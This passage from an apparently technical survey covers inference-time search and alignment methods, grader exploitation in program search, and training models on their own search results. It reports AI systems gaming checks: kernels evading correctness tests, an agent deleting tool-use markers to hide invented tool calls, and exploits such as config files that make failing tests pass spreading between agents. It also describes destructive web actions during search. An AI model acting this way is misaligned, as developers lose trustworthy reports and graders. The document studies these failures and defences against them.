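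Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n against the claim that it is a poor method. Block also co-wrote the pessimism and caution papers. They observe that developers rarely know the true numerical reward of an open-ended answer. People or a strong model compare answers in pairs, so the natural measure of success is the win rate, the probability that the chosen answer beats another one, with ties counted as half. An evaluator's error should then be measured as the share of ordinary pairs it ranks in the wrong order. Doubling every score would change the mean squared error but not the order, and best-of-n uses only the order.

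With these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in both win rate and the number of samples it needs. They also prove that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than their own variant. The proofs of Huang and colleagues concern average reward and squared error, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

Best-of-n still fails when n is too large. In the example with 1% of answers overrated, the scorer puts only about 2% of ordinary pairs in the wrong order, yet best-of-1,000 almost always returns one of the worst answers. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a variant that penalises the amount by which any answer's probability exceeds M times its original value. They prove that, with a well-tuned penalty, the variant is optimal and its guaranteed performance does not decay as the number of samples grows. A policy that incurs no penalty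 raises no answer's probability more than M-fold, the same kind of limit that a quantilizer enforces with q = 1/M.

Win rate measures tone or helpfulness better than safety, because it counts every loss equally, whether the answer is slightly duller than its rival or explains how to make a weapon. A method can therefore be optimal by win rate and still return a rare, very harmful answer more often than a developer would accept.

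### Sampling from the RLHF target

The title of Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, sums up another approach. Their method, QAlign, aims to draw samples from the RLHF solution instead of looking for the highest reward. It uses a Markov chain, a sequence of answers in which each depends only on the one before:

1. Start with one answer from the policy.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that point, and have the policy write a new ending.
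3. Score the new answer and accept it with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old) / β) × length_old / length_new)

4. If the program rejects the new answer, keep the old one. In either case, repeat from step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, return the most common final answer in the chain. For open-ended text, return the answer that shares the most wording with the others.

The acceptance rule omits the policy's probabilities because the policy writes the new endings, so its preferences already shape the proposals. The method therefore works with models that return only text. The ratio of lengths corrects for the choice of where to cut the answer, since any particular position is less likely to be chosen in a longer answer. With β = 0.5 and equal lengths, the program always accepts an answer with a higher reward and accepts one whose reward is 0.5 lower about 37% of the time. As the chain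 grows, its answers approach the RLHF distribution for that β. More computation improves the approximation without changing the target distribution, whereas increasing n in best-of-n strengthens the selection.

Faria and Smith applied QAlign to an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained on example answers but not on preferences. With 1,024 answers per question on five benchmarks, QAlign averaged 67.1% and best-of-n 53.5%. On TruthfulQA, the scores were 51.5% and 45.3%. Much of QAlign's 14-point average lead comes from voting, since a simple majority vote with no reward model averaged 62.3%, only about 5 points below QAlign. A DPO-trained version of the same model reached 65.6% with majority voting. In a separate test with a reward model trained specifically for mathematics, best-of-n was ahead for a time before its errors began to increase, while QAlign kept improving.

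A fixed target is safe only if the reward model's errors are small compared with β. At β = 0.5, a chain that reached an answer scored 5 too high would accept an ordinary replacement of the same length about once in 22,000 attempts, so that answer could dominate the final vote. The n-fold cap doesn't apply either, because each new ending continues text selected in earlier rounds. The chain can therefore build up an unlikely answer in stages, much as a tree search can.

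### Limiting the average harm

The other way to deal with a flawed reward is to measure harm separately. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, start from the RLHF objective and add a condition that the average cost, as a second model scores it, must not exceed a limit τ. A standard technique from optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier, turns the condition into a price. The search then uses a single score:

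reward − λ × cost

Developers often set such a price by hand. Chittepu and colleagues calculate it:

1. Sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts, and score them for reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each answer by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β) and calculate the average cost under those weights.
3. Raise λ if the average is above τ and lower it if the average is below, halving the interval each time. This works because the average cost never increases as λ rises.
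4. Give the combined score to any search method, which needs no other change.

They prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and answers increase, but the bound is very loose. If β and the maximum reward, cost and λ are all 1, keeping the sampling term in the bound below 0.1 would take about 240 million answers per prompt.

The calculation finds the right penalty weight λ for a policy that follows the RLHF formula. Chittepu and colleagues say that the same interpretation applies directly to best-of-n, but best-of-n follows a different distribution. Suppose that 1% of answers are harmful, with reward 3 and cost 1, that the rest have reward and cost 0, and that β is 1. For a cost limit of 0.1, the method sets λ at about 0.60. Harmful answers then have a combined score of about 2.4, while harmless ones score 0, so best-of-100 returns a harmful answer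 63% of the time. Its average cost is therefore about 0.63, more than six times the limit. A developer should check the average cost with the search method and n that will actually be used.

In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments with 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, the calculated value of λ worked for best-of-n. Smaller values broke the limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. According to separate reward and cost models from the Beaver project, best-of-n with the calculated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the Llama model unchanged. Safe RLHF, which trains the policy under the same kind of limit, did better still. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2.0 made hardly any difference. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini mostly judges overall quality, because its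 helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. Alternatively, the search may have partly exploited errors that the Beaver models share with the scorers it used, since the training data came from the same research group.

For methods that choose one token at a time, the paper calls the calculated value of λ a heuristic. By the Beaver scores, all three of these methods made the Llama model less helpful but also less harmful than it was without guidance. The best of them used a value model, as Mudgal and colleagues do, and its replies became steadily less harmful as λ rose.

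A limit on the average cost also leaves some requests unprotected. A policy that always answers one request in 50 harmfully and the others safely can still meet the limit. Costs in this framework can be negative, so very safe answers to some people can offset harmful answers to others.

### A safety budget for every answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a limit for each answer instead. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a budget and has the search keep track of how much remains. The budget z starts at d, and each new token reduces it by that token's cost:

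z_next = (z − cost) / γ

The discount factor γ was 0.999 in the experiments, so it can nearly be ignored. With a budget of 10 and three pieces of text that cost 2, 3 and 6, the remaining budget goes from 10 to 8, then 5, then −1. Once the remaining budget reaches zero, the program replaces the answer's task score with a very large penalty. If costs are never negative, a spent budget cannot recover, so a finished answer with budget left stayed within the limit throughout.

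The search is a form of beam search:

1. Sample 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Subtract the costs and penalise every continuation that has used up its budget.
3. If none is left within budget, sample again, but forbid each token at the positions where the failed continuations used it.
4. Keep the best quarter and repeat until the answer is complete or reaches 128 tokens.

An optional network, the critic, takes the language model's internal state as input and predicts the final task score and whether any budget will remain at the end. It has about 0.7 billion parameters and is trained on answers from the unguided model. The search penalises a continuation if the critic's estimated chance of finishing within budget is 50% or less. This penalty could make the search discard an opening that usually leads to harm but could still end in a refusal.

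"Almost surely" in the title means with probability one. The theorem applies an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. Any policy with even a small chance of exceeding it would then have an infinite expected cost, so if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it never exceeds the budget. This guarantee covers an ideal policy but not the beam search, which may fail to find a safe continuation and, after a second failed attempt, carries on with an unsafe one. The theorem also requires nonnegative costs, but the cost model in the experiments can give negative scores, so a program would have to set these to zero for the argument to apply.

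Ji and colleagues tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety prompts, with two 7-billion-parameter models, Alpaca (no safety training) and Beaver (safety-trained). "Penalty" in the table means reward minus five times cost, with the factor of five set by hand.

| Method | Alpaca, within budget | Alpaca, average cost | Alpaca, average reward | Beaver, within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
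| No search | 29.5% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 75.9% |
| Best-of-200, penalty | 54.2% | −0.72 | 5.25 | 85.8% |
| Best-of-200, budget | 60.1% | 0.67 | 7.51 | 97.8% |
| Beam search, penalty | 50.2% | −1.02 | 6.58 | 87.4% |
| Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 0.64 | 8.29 | 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | −0.63 | 7.08 | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 100% |

With a penalty, Alpaca's average cost was lower than with a budget, but more of its answers exceeded the limit, because controlling the average doesn't keep each answer within the limit. For Alpaca, most of InferenceGuard's advantage over beam search with a budget probably comes from the second attempt in step 3, since the critic added only 3 points. The second attempt also moves the output further from what the trained policy would normally produce. If 128 failed continuations have used most of the likely tokens at some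 position, the model has to choose an unlikely one there. This may be why some of the published examples are awkwardly worded.

The same cost model guided the search and judged the results, so the 100% figure shows only that the search finds answers that this model rates as safe, not that every answer was harmless. The test cannot detect the safety hacking that Wachi and colleagues describe. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks to future work.

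A budget of this kind tends to favour short answers, because each token can use up some of the budget and none can restore it. When ARGS chose tokens using the cost model, 81.6% of Alpaca's answers stayed within budget, but their average reward was only 0.19. Ji and colleagues attribute ARGS's poor rewards to very short answers. Refusals are usually short, so the same tendency should make the search more likely to keep them.

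### What would change in a tree search

The methods ask different things of the evaluator, and only two of them have been through tests that score unfinished text.

| Method | What it requires of the evaluator | Main cost beyond best-of-n | Kind of selection studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Nothing, for the bound on harm | None | Theory only |
| Soft best-of-n with HedgeTune | A sample with true quality labels | One calibration | Whole answers |
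| Chi-squared pessimism | Small squared error on ordinary samples | Very little | Whole answers |
| Caution | Accuracy on typical answers; access to activations | Training a predictor, then roughly one more reward-model pass per answer | Whole answers |
| Sriraman and Block's variant | Correct order for most ordinary pairs | Little | Theory for whole answers |
| QAlign | Errors that are small compared with β | Rounds must run one after another | Whole answers with rewritten endings |
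| Lagrangian reward | A separate cost model | One calibration, then a cost score per answer | Whole answers and single tokens |
| InferenceGuard | Costs for unfinished text, or a trained critic | 65–71 seconds per Alpaca answer, against 58 for best-of-200 | Beam search in 32-token blocks |

When a program selects at every block, the caps on the probability ratio multiply, as they do with best-of-n. Choosing at random from the top 10% at each of eight blocks can make an answer up to 100 million times as likely. To keep the total cap at 10, the program would have to choose from the top 75% at each block, which is very mild selection. A developer could instead select strongly at one or two blocks and sample normally at the rest. The caps on the weights in chi-squared pessimism also multiply, because they apply to each choice separately.

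InferenceGuard's budget carries over to a tree more easily, because the remaining budget depends only on the text so far and each node can store its own. In MCTS, however, one very large penalty would dominate a branch's average, as one very large error does. The search would then avoid the branch even if nearly all its continuations were safe. Deleting nodes that have used up their budget would prevent this. None of the experiments above used MCTS, although other researchers have built a safety score into MCTS to generate training data.

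## Search over programs and actions by language-model agents

Language-model agents can search over actions, such as clicks on a website, and over programs, as well as over text. A discarded branch of text leaves nothing behind, but an action can have lasting effects even if the search later abandons it. Programs can run in isolation, but other programs often score them, and a candidate can sometimes pass those checks without doing the task.

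### Searching over actions

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a search for agents that operate websites. They tested it on WebArena and VisualWebArena, which contain working copies of shopping, forum and other sites. In the main experiments, GPT-4o both proposed the actions and scored the results. Before the agent commits to a course of action, the program repeats these steps:

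1. It takes the most promising page from a list of pages still to explore, beginning with the current one.
2. GPT-4o receives the task, the screenshots and the actions so far, and classifies the state as a success (1), on the way to success (0.5) or a failure (0). The program averages 20 such judgements.
3. If the average reaches a threshold, or the program has scored 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page found.
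4. Otherwise, the program samples 20 possible next actions from GPT-4o and keeps the five most frequent.
5. It carries out each of these and adds the resulting page to the list, ranked by the score of the page it came from.
6. To return to an earlier page, it resets the site and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text.

Search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded on 24.5% without search and 37.0% with search scored by GPT-4o. When the benchmark's own programmed test of success scored the search instead, the rate was 43.5%, so errors in GPT-4o's scores lowered it by about 6.5 points.

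The policy's probabilities matter only in step 4. After that, all five actions rank equally, and the search has no equivalent of the prior in PUCT. If GPT-4o would end the task and decline a request in 19 of 20 samples, the remaining sample still becomes a branch that the search may try.

Koh and colleagues could reset their test sites, but an order placed on a real shopping site would remain. They call an action destructive if it changes a site irreversibly and is hard to backtrack from, and they expect real deployments to exclude such actions from the search. They suggest that a classifier could predict which actions are destructive, hand-written rules could block certain pages, or the search could run in a learned simulation of the site. They also suggest building the constraint into the value function. However, the value function in the algorithm above scores a page only after the program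 has carried out the action that leads to it, so preventing damage requires checking the proposed action first.

Better scoring of the resulting pages does not solve this problem, because the agent has already taken the actions that led to them. If 1% of the actions a search tries are destructive and it tries 20, the chance of damage is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, whichever branch it then chooses. In a search over text, by contrast, a good scorer can discard harmful answers before anyone sees them. Backtracking could add to the damage, because repeating a path that includes an order would place the order again. Best-of-n over whole attempts also makes destructive actions harder to prevent, as Koh and colleagues point out, because the agent has to finish each attempt before it is scored.

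### What changes when candidates are programs

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches over programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, a user-supplied evaluator runs and scores each new one, and the higher-scoring programs become the starting points for later rounds. In the paper's usual set-up, each program is itself a search procedure that has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can.

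A programmed grader fails differently from a learned reward. A confident tone does not influence it, and it usually gives the same program the same score. When it does, a program that exploits a gap between what the code checks and what the developer wants will succeed every time. The program may also run on the same machine as the grader, with access to its memory or files, so it could edit the grader, whereas a written answer can only mislead a reward model.

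The other change is that later candidates build on earlier ones. The n-fold cap relies on every sample coming from the same distribution. Choosing at every block already loosens the cap, because the caps for each block multiply. In a program search, the prompt also changes. Suppose a model writes an exploit once in 10,000 programs when its prompt contains only honest code. A run of 5,000 programs has a 39% chance of producing at least one. If that exploit scores well, it enters later prompts, and the one-in-10,000 rate no longer applies.

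### How searches have exploited their graders

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster GPU programs (kernels). Commercial and open language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, proposed the kernels. The grader checked each kernel's output against PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and measured its speed. In its report, the company says that the system found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in "a small percentage of cases". In its public statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company instead says "a number of cases". An outside Twitter user who tested the kernels helped identify the problem.

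In the company's later study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a public set of kernel problems. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after they excluded more than 80 flawed tasks. The drop reflects faults in the tasks as well as any cheating. One of their "cheating" kernels ran 124 times faster than PyTorch by hard-coding the number 1 as the result of a softmax, an operation that turns numbers into shares of a total. The task applied softmax to a single number, whose share is always 1, so the kernel's output was correct and the fault lay in the task. They excluded many other tasks because the PyTorch code used for comparison was inefficient.

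A search can also change the evidence that its grader relies on. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code. The program keeps an archive of working agents and picks parents that score well and have few offspring, a balance similar to PUCT's. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports that after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50% of the tasks used from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. Much of that gain was probably genuine, because the same agent scored 28.9% on a coding benchmark the search had never used, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

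In a separate experiment, an agent exploited its grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result instead of using the tool. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool, then checked whether the markers appeared in the model's own text. They hid the checking functions from the agents and told them not to change the markers. After only two rounds of changes in its lineage, one agent got the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers from the log, although the invented tool calls continued. Another agent reduced the invented calls without this exploit but scored lower, at 1.67.

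Zhang and colleagues found this themselves, and their archive records each agent's ancestry. The edit looks like ordinary tidying, and a comment in the new code describes it as a switch from text markers to a structured format, so the model may not have been trying to defeat the check. The search would have kept the edit whatever the model intended, because it selects for the score. Agents exploited the measure more often when they could see the checking functions, which suggests that some exploits did depend on knowing how the grader worked.

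In mathematics, the gap is often between a condition and the verifier's approximation of it. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was verifiers that tested a global condition, such as a function never being negative, at only a limited set of points. For example, the function −sin²(1000πx) passes a verifier that checks every multiple of 1/1000, because it is zero at those points, but it is negative everywhere else. They list unreliable queries to cheap language models as another cause, so the searches could exploit learned judgements as well as programmed tests.

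*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a formula whose value falls as a procedure simplifies a singularity, a point where a geometric shape is not smooth. In the first few runs, some formulas used information that revealed how far the procedure had gone, such as the number of certain surfaces it had created. A formula that counts down with each step will fall whether or not the singularity has become simpler. The researchers redesigned the test so that formulas received only a fixed list of the singularity's own properties. Refining such design choices took more time than any other part of the project.

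### Whether training makes exploits rarer

None of these accounts compares a preference-trained model with an untrained one in the same search. Refusal training probably has little effect here, because a request for faster code is harmless. The relevant property is closer to honesty. The models have also had other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which can teach a model to exploit graders.

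*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta et al., 2026) measured how often 12 models took shortcuts planted in 21 text games. Each attempt was a series of three games, and on average models used a given type of shortcut in 17.2% of attempts. The averages ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, so a model's training matters. But a low rate for one exploit did not guarantee a low rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the solution, yet it exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the file in 1.8% of attempts and exploited the bug in 36%. The bug figures are rough because they come from about 25 attempts per model, and the test counted any reading of the hidden file as an exploit, even if the model did not use it.

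In further tests with five models, harder games usually led to more exploits, and forbidding exploits reduced the rate, but not to zero. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by MIRI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, cites 2025 tests by the evaluation group METR in which instructions had an even weaker effect. The exploit rate was still 70% when the prompt asked for a solution "without taking any shortcuts".

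Opportunities to exploit graders are common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through a computer's command line. Frontier models given only the task description could exploit the grader in 323 of them, or 16%. This figure does not measure how often a model would exploit graders during ordinary work.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring a whole search. Agents based on three frontier models repeatedly improved code against public tests, and the researchers then scored the code on hidden tests. In 73.8% of runs on KernelBench and 46.8% of runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the public score rose without any gain on the hidden tests. The share of such runs grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100, much as a learned reward and true quality diverge under stronger selection.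 But this definition of reward hacking also covers overfitting, where code fits the public tests too closely without attacking the grader.

More search does not always make agents exploit the grader more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) studied agents whose supporting code was repeatedly rewritten by a search. On kernel tasks not used for selection, later agents exploited the grader less often than earlier ones. The experiment covered 38 combinations of kernel and context and does not identify which rewrites caused the decline.

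### How an exploit spreads

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied what happens when one agent's exploit enters another agent's prompt. They first trained small open models on documents about the test environment, then used reinforcement learning with a grader that had known weaknesses. One resulting model mainly added a configuration file that made failing tests count as passes, and another mainly ended the test program early with an exit code that signals success.

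The team then showed other models some of these agents' passing programs as references for different tasks. They counted a new program as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak grader and failed a strict one. The table gives results for the configuration-file trick. The last column covers only tasks the model failed on its first attempt, and shows how often it used an exploit after seeing the test errors.

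| Model | 3 programs shown | 10 programs shown | 10 shown, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

In a related test without exposure to exploits, an ordinary model wrote plans for 13 others to implement, and none of the 13 used an exploit on more than about 1% of problems. A developer who measured Gemini 3.1 Pro in that setting would greatly underestimate how often it would use exploits in a search whose shared code already contained one. The low figures for some models also depend on how the models were exposed. Llama 3.3 copied almost no exploits in the tests in the table, but it used an exploit on 40.9% of problems when the model that favoured the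 configuration-file trick wrote the plans and revised them after failures.

A model that copies may not intend to cheat. Hu and colleagues point out that the configuration file resembles ordinary test equipment, and models copied it more readily than a bare command to exit. Roth and colleagues found a related pattern within a single agent, where a model that had used the planted solution once in a series of ten word games with shared memory almost always used it again. By then the model also knew where the file was, so the result does not show that its attitude to cheating had changed.

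Hu and colleagues also studied chains in which each model sees k passing programs from the one before. Let x be the share of exploits among passing programs, θ the chance that a model copies an exploit when exactly one of its k references contains it, and u the model's success rate when no reference does. When x is small, about kx of the prompts contain one exploit, so the next model produces exploits at a rate of kxθ. Dividing by the rate of passing programs, which is roughly u, gives

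next share of exploits = x × kθ/u

With k = 5 and θ = 10%, the share falls by more than a third at each link if the model solves 80% of the tasks honestly. If it solves only 30%, the share rises by two thirds, because there are fewer honest solutions to dilute the exploits. In the experiments, exploits persisted in several chains on hard tasks after the original agent had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, exploits became more common and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

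The formula assumes the references are a random sample of passing programs. A search that favours high scores could spread an exploit faster. Lange and colleagues, for example, show the language model up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel with a falsely high speed would come last, as the best example.

### Stopping exploits of programmed graders

A developer can block a known exploit of a programmed grader without retraining the model. The strict grader in Hu and colleagues' study runs each solution in a separate process and compares its output as plain text, which defeats all three tricks they examined. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a kernel-search system with similar precautions. The system prevents candidate code from accessing the correct output, rejects code that alters the timer or the tests, and restores numerical settings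 before timing the reference code. It also instructs the model not to cheat, but does not rely on those instructions. Zhong and colleagues propose a loop for exploits that nobody has yet found, in which a hacker looks for weaknesses in the grader and a fixer repairs them.

A language-model reviewer can catch exploits that the tests miss, but it reintroduces the errors of a learned evaluator. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate reviewers blocked most exploits but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more exploits through when they could see that the program had passed the weak grader. A search that uses both tests and a reviewer should therefore hide the test results from the reviewer.

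## Training a model on the results of its own search

A developer can also use search to produce training data. If the model learns to produce in one attempt answers that the search took many attempts to find, whatever the search favoured becomes part of how the model behaves without search. Tests on single samples can then detect the change. But the next search starts from the changed model, so small shifts can build up over repeated rounds.

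### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, learned by repeating four steps:

1. It plays against itself, choosing each move with 1,600 steps of MCTS. A prior over moves and a value model guide the search.
2. Training shifts the prior towards the moves that the search chose.
3. Training shifts the value model towards the actual winner of each game.
4. The program starts again with the updated prior and value model.

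A better prior makes the same search stronger, and the stronger search gives the prior a better target.

Within one search, the prior loses influence as simulations accumulate. The loop also weakens the original policy by replacing the prior after every round. In the earlier worked example, a policy refused 99% of the time and an evaluator mistakenly valued compliance above refusal. Ten simulations raised the share of compliance from 1% to 17%. If training reproduces that share exactly and each later round does the same with ten more simulations, compliance rises to 45%, then 70%, then 84%. Three short searches with training in between move the policy about as far as one search with 100 simulations. In Go, the third step would correct the mistaken value because the program finds out who won, but a mistake in a reward model persists unless someone supplies new labels.

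The loop also works outside games when success is easy to check. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) reports that a robot policy acting without search succeeded on 13.3% of test tasks before training on search results, 20.0% after one round and 46.7% after two. Value guidance also improved, as replacing the first value function with the second raised success from 40.0% to 66.7% when the first-round policy was held fixed. All these figures are multiples of one fifteenth, so the test set may have been very small.

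### Iterated amplification

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes using the same loop to align AI systems. The loop starts with a weak policy that is close enough to aligned. The amplification step calls this policy many times to get a better answer than one call would give. For example, it might split a question into parts and answer each, or keep notes and think for longer. The distillation step trains the policy to give the amplified answer directly, and then the loop repeats.

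Christiano's argument starts from the premise that it is hard to find a reward that accurately tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's loop instead converges on a policy that its improvement step no longer changes. If each improvement step makes the policy more capable and keeps it aligned, the policy stays aligned through every round, however capable it becomes.

Christiano acknowledges that MCTS does not meet this condition when it pursues a simple goal in the real world. A reader explains in a reply to the post that MCTS maximises a given function, and that maximising an imperfect function strongly enough does not preserve alignment. Christiano has more hope for thinking longer, which might make a policy that aims to be aligned both smarter and more aligned. On this view, a tree search guided by a reward model is a risky form of amplification, because it can exploit the reward model's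 errors. A search in which the policy judges its own branches is closer to the proposal, but it still selects for whatever the policy grades highly.

One objection is that small errors compound. Suppose a model answers 0.1% of questions wrongly, the amplified system splits each question into ten parts, and one wrong part spoils the whole answer. The amplified system is then wrong about 1% of the time. If each round trains the model to copy the amplified system exactly, the error rate reaches 9.5% after a second round and 63% after a third. A system that asks the same question three times and takes the majority answer would instead cut the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0003% in one round if the errors were independent. Errors by the same model usually aren't independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on how the system combines the model's answers.

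Another objection is that a system can misbehave even if none of its parts does. A model that would refuse to plan a burglary might still answer questions, in separate calls, about how a lock works, when a shop closes and how quickly its alarm sounds, because no single call contains anything to refuse. Critics of amplification add that a large collection of calls could carry out a plan that can't be recognised within any one of them, in which case aligning each call would not control the plan. Christiano agrees that aligned parts can carry out unaligned optimisation. His proposal depends on finding ways to gain capability without unaligned optimisation, and he has suggested simple experiments to test whether that is possible.

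Distillation adds a risk of its own, because training a policy to match the amplified system's answers on one set of questions does not determine how it will behave on others. One reader of the post calls making this step safe the hardest part of the proposal. Suggestions in the discussion include adversarial training, verification and tools for inspecting a model's internals, but the same reader doubts that a policy trained under such restrictions could compete with one trained without them. Another reader points out that even a badly played game of Go ends with a winner, which gives the training loop an external check, but a model that answers open questions has no such check.

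### One round of training on a preference reward

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tried one round of the AlphaZero loop on language models. They ran MCTS on the training prompts, fine-tuned the policy on the good results, and retrained the evaluators on all the results. The good results were correct solutions for school mathematics and the five highest-scoring of ten answers to each prompt for the preference task.

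| Policy | Evaluators used in MCTS | GSM8K accuracy | Preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No search | 41.4% | 0.39 |
| Trained on search results | No search | 47.9% | 1.87 |
| Original | Original | 51.9% | 2.22 |
| Original | Retrained | 53.2% | 2.48 |
| Trained on search results | Original | 54.1% | 2.53 |
| Trained on search results | Retrained | 56.5% | 2.67 |

When run without search, the trained policy kept about 60% of the gain from search in mathematics and about 80% in the preference task. Fine-tuning on the best ordinary samples raised the preference reward only to 1.16. PPO reached 2.53 without search, higher than either method, but it updated the policy many times.

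All the preference figures come from the reward model that also supplied the evaluators' training labels, so the policy may have partly learned to exploit that model's errors. The experiment shows that a policy can learn most of the reward gain that search provides, but it cannot show what happens to trained refusals, because the GPT-2 policy had no preference training.

### STAIR: search for safer reasoning

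Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the loop in *STAIR* to improve safety directly. They argue that ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse by reflex, which a jailbreak can bypass by preventing the first words of a refusal. Their method trains a model to reason about the risks before it answers.

The researchers first had GPT-4o write structured reasoning for 10,000 safety prompts and 10,000 general ones. Each example has titled steps followed by a separate final answer, which is a clear refusal if the steps identify a harmful request. After removing badly formatted examples and unsafe answers, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct on the rest.

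The fine-tuned model then generated its own data using what they call safety-informed MCTS. Each node is a reasoning step, and the program samples four possible next steps when it expands a node. It chooses branches by their average reward plus a bonus that depends only on visit counts. The policy's probabilities therefore affect which steps the program samples but have no separate weight in the choice, unlike in PUCT. After each rollout, the model itself rates the final answer for helpfulness, H, and safety, S, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The team wanted a reward that met these conditions:

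- A safe answer always earns more than an unsafe one.
- Greater helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one.
- When safety is fixed at a suitable level, differences in reward equal differences in helpfulness. The same holds for safety when helpfulness is fixed at a suitable level.

The formula they chose is

R = S × H + 2S

If every answer is fully safe, as on most harmless prompts, the safety score S is 1 and the reward R is H + 2, where H is the helpfulness score. Adding 2 to every reward does not change which branch scores highest, so the search works like plain MCTS for helpfulness. A safe answer gets a reward of 1 if it is useless and 3 if it is very helpful. An unsafe answer gets −1 if it is useless and −3 if it gives detailed help.

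The formula ranks safe finished answers above unsafe ones, but MCTS compares the average values of branches. Suppose one reasoning step always leads to a refusal worth 1. Another leads to a helpful, safe answer worth 3 with probability 1 − u and to a detailed harmful answer worth −3 with probability u. The second branch averages 3 − 6u, so the search favors it whenever u is below one third. Comparisons further down that branch can still train the model to avoid the unsafe continuations.

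The team used DPO to train the model on pairs of steps that followed the same partial reasoning but had clearly different values. They repeated the search and training three times, each time using the latest model as the reference, and added jailbreak prompts in the last two rounds. The table shows the results for Llama without search. StrongReject measures how well the model resists harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak methods, with 1 as the best score. WildChat measures how often it refuses highly toxic prompts from real users, AlpacaEval how often its answers beat GPT-4's, and InfoFlow how well it judges privacy.

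| Stage | StrongReject | WildChat | AlpacaEval | InfoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.405 | 47.9% | 25.6% | 0.42 |
| After fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning | 0.654 | 50.7% | 31.2% | 0.79 |
| Round 1 | 0.696 | 58.0% | 34.5% | 0.80 |
| Round 2 | 0.797 | 69.0% | 36.2% | 0.77 |
| Round 3 | 0.880 | 69.9% | 38.7% | 0.74 |

About half the gain on StrongReject came from GPT-4o's reasoning, before any search. The rest came from data the model generated and judged itself. GPT-4o graded the StrongReject answers, so the improvement does not just reflect the model rating its own answers more highly. Qwen's score rose similarly, from 0.381 to 0.736 after fine-tuning and to 0.849 after three rounds.

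Repeating the search improved Llama's StrongReject score, which was 0.880 after three rounds but 0.734 when Zhang and colleagues generated data for all the prompts in a single round. The results also depended on how the model learned from the search. Fine-tuning on the best complete answers from the first round lowered the StrongReject score from 0.654 to 0.622 and AlpacaEval wins from 31.2% to 28.1%. DPO instead raised the StrongReject score, to 0.666 with complete answers and 0.696 with single steps.

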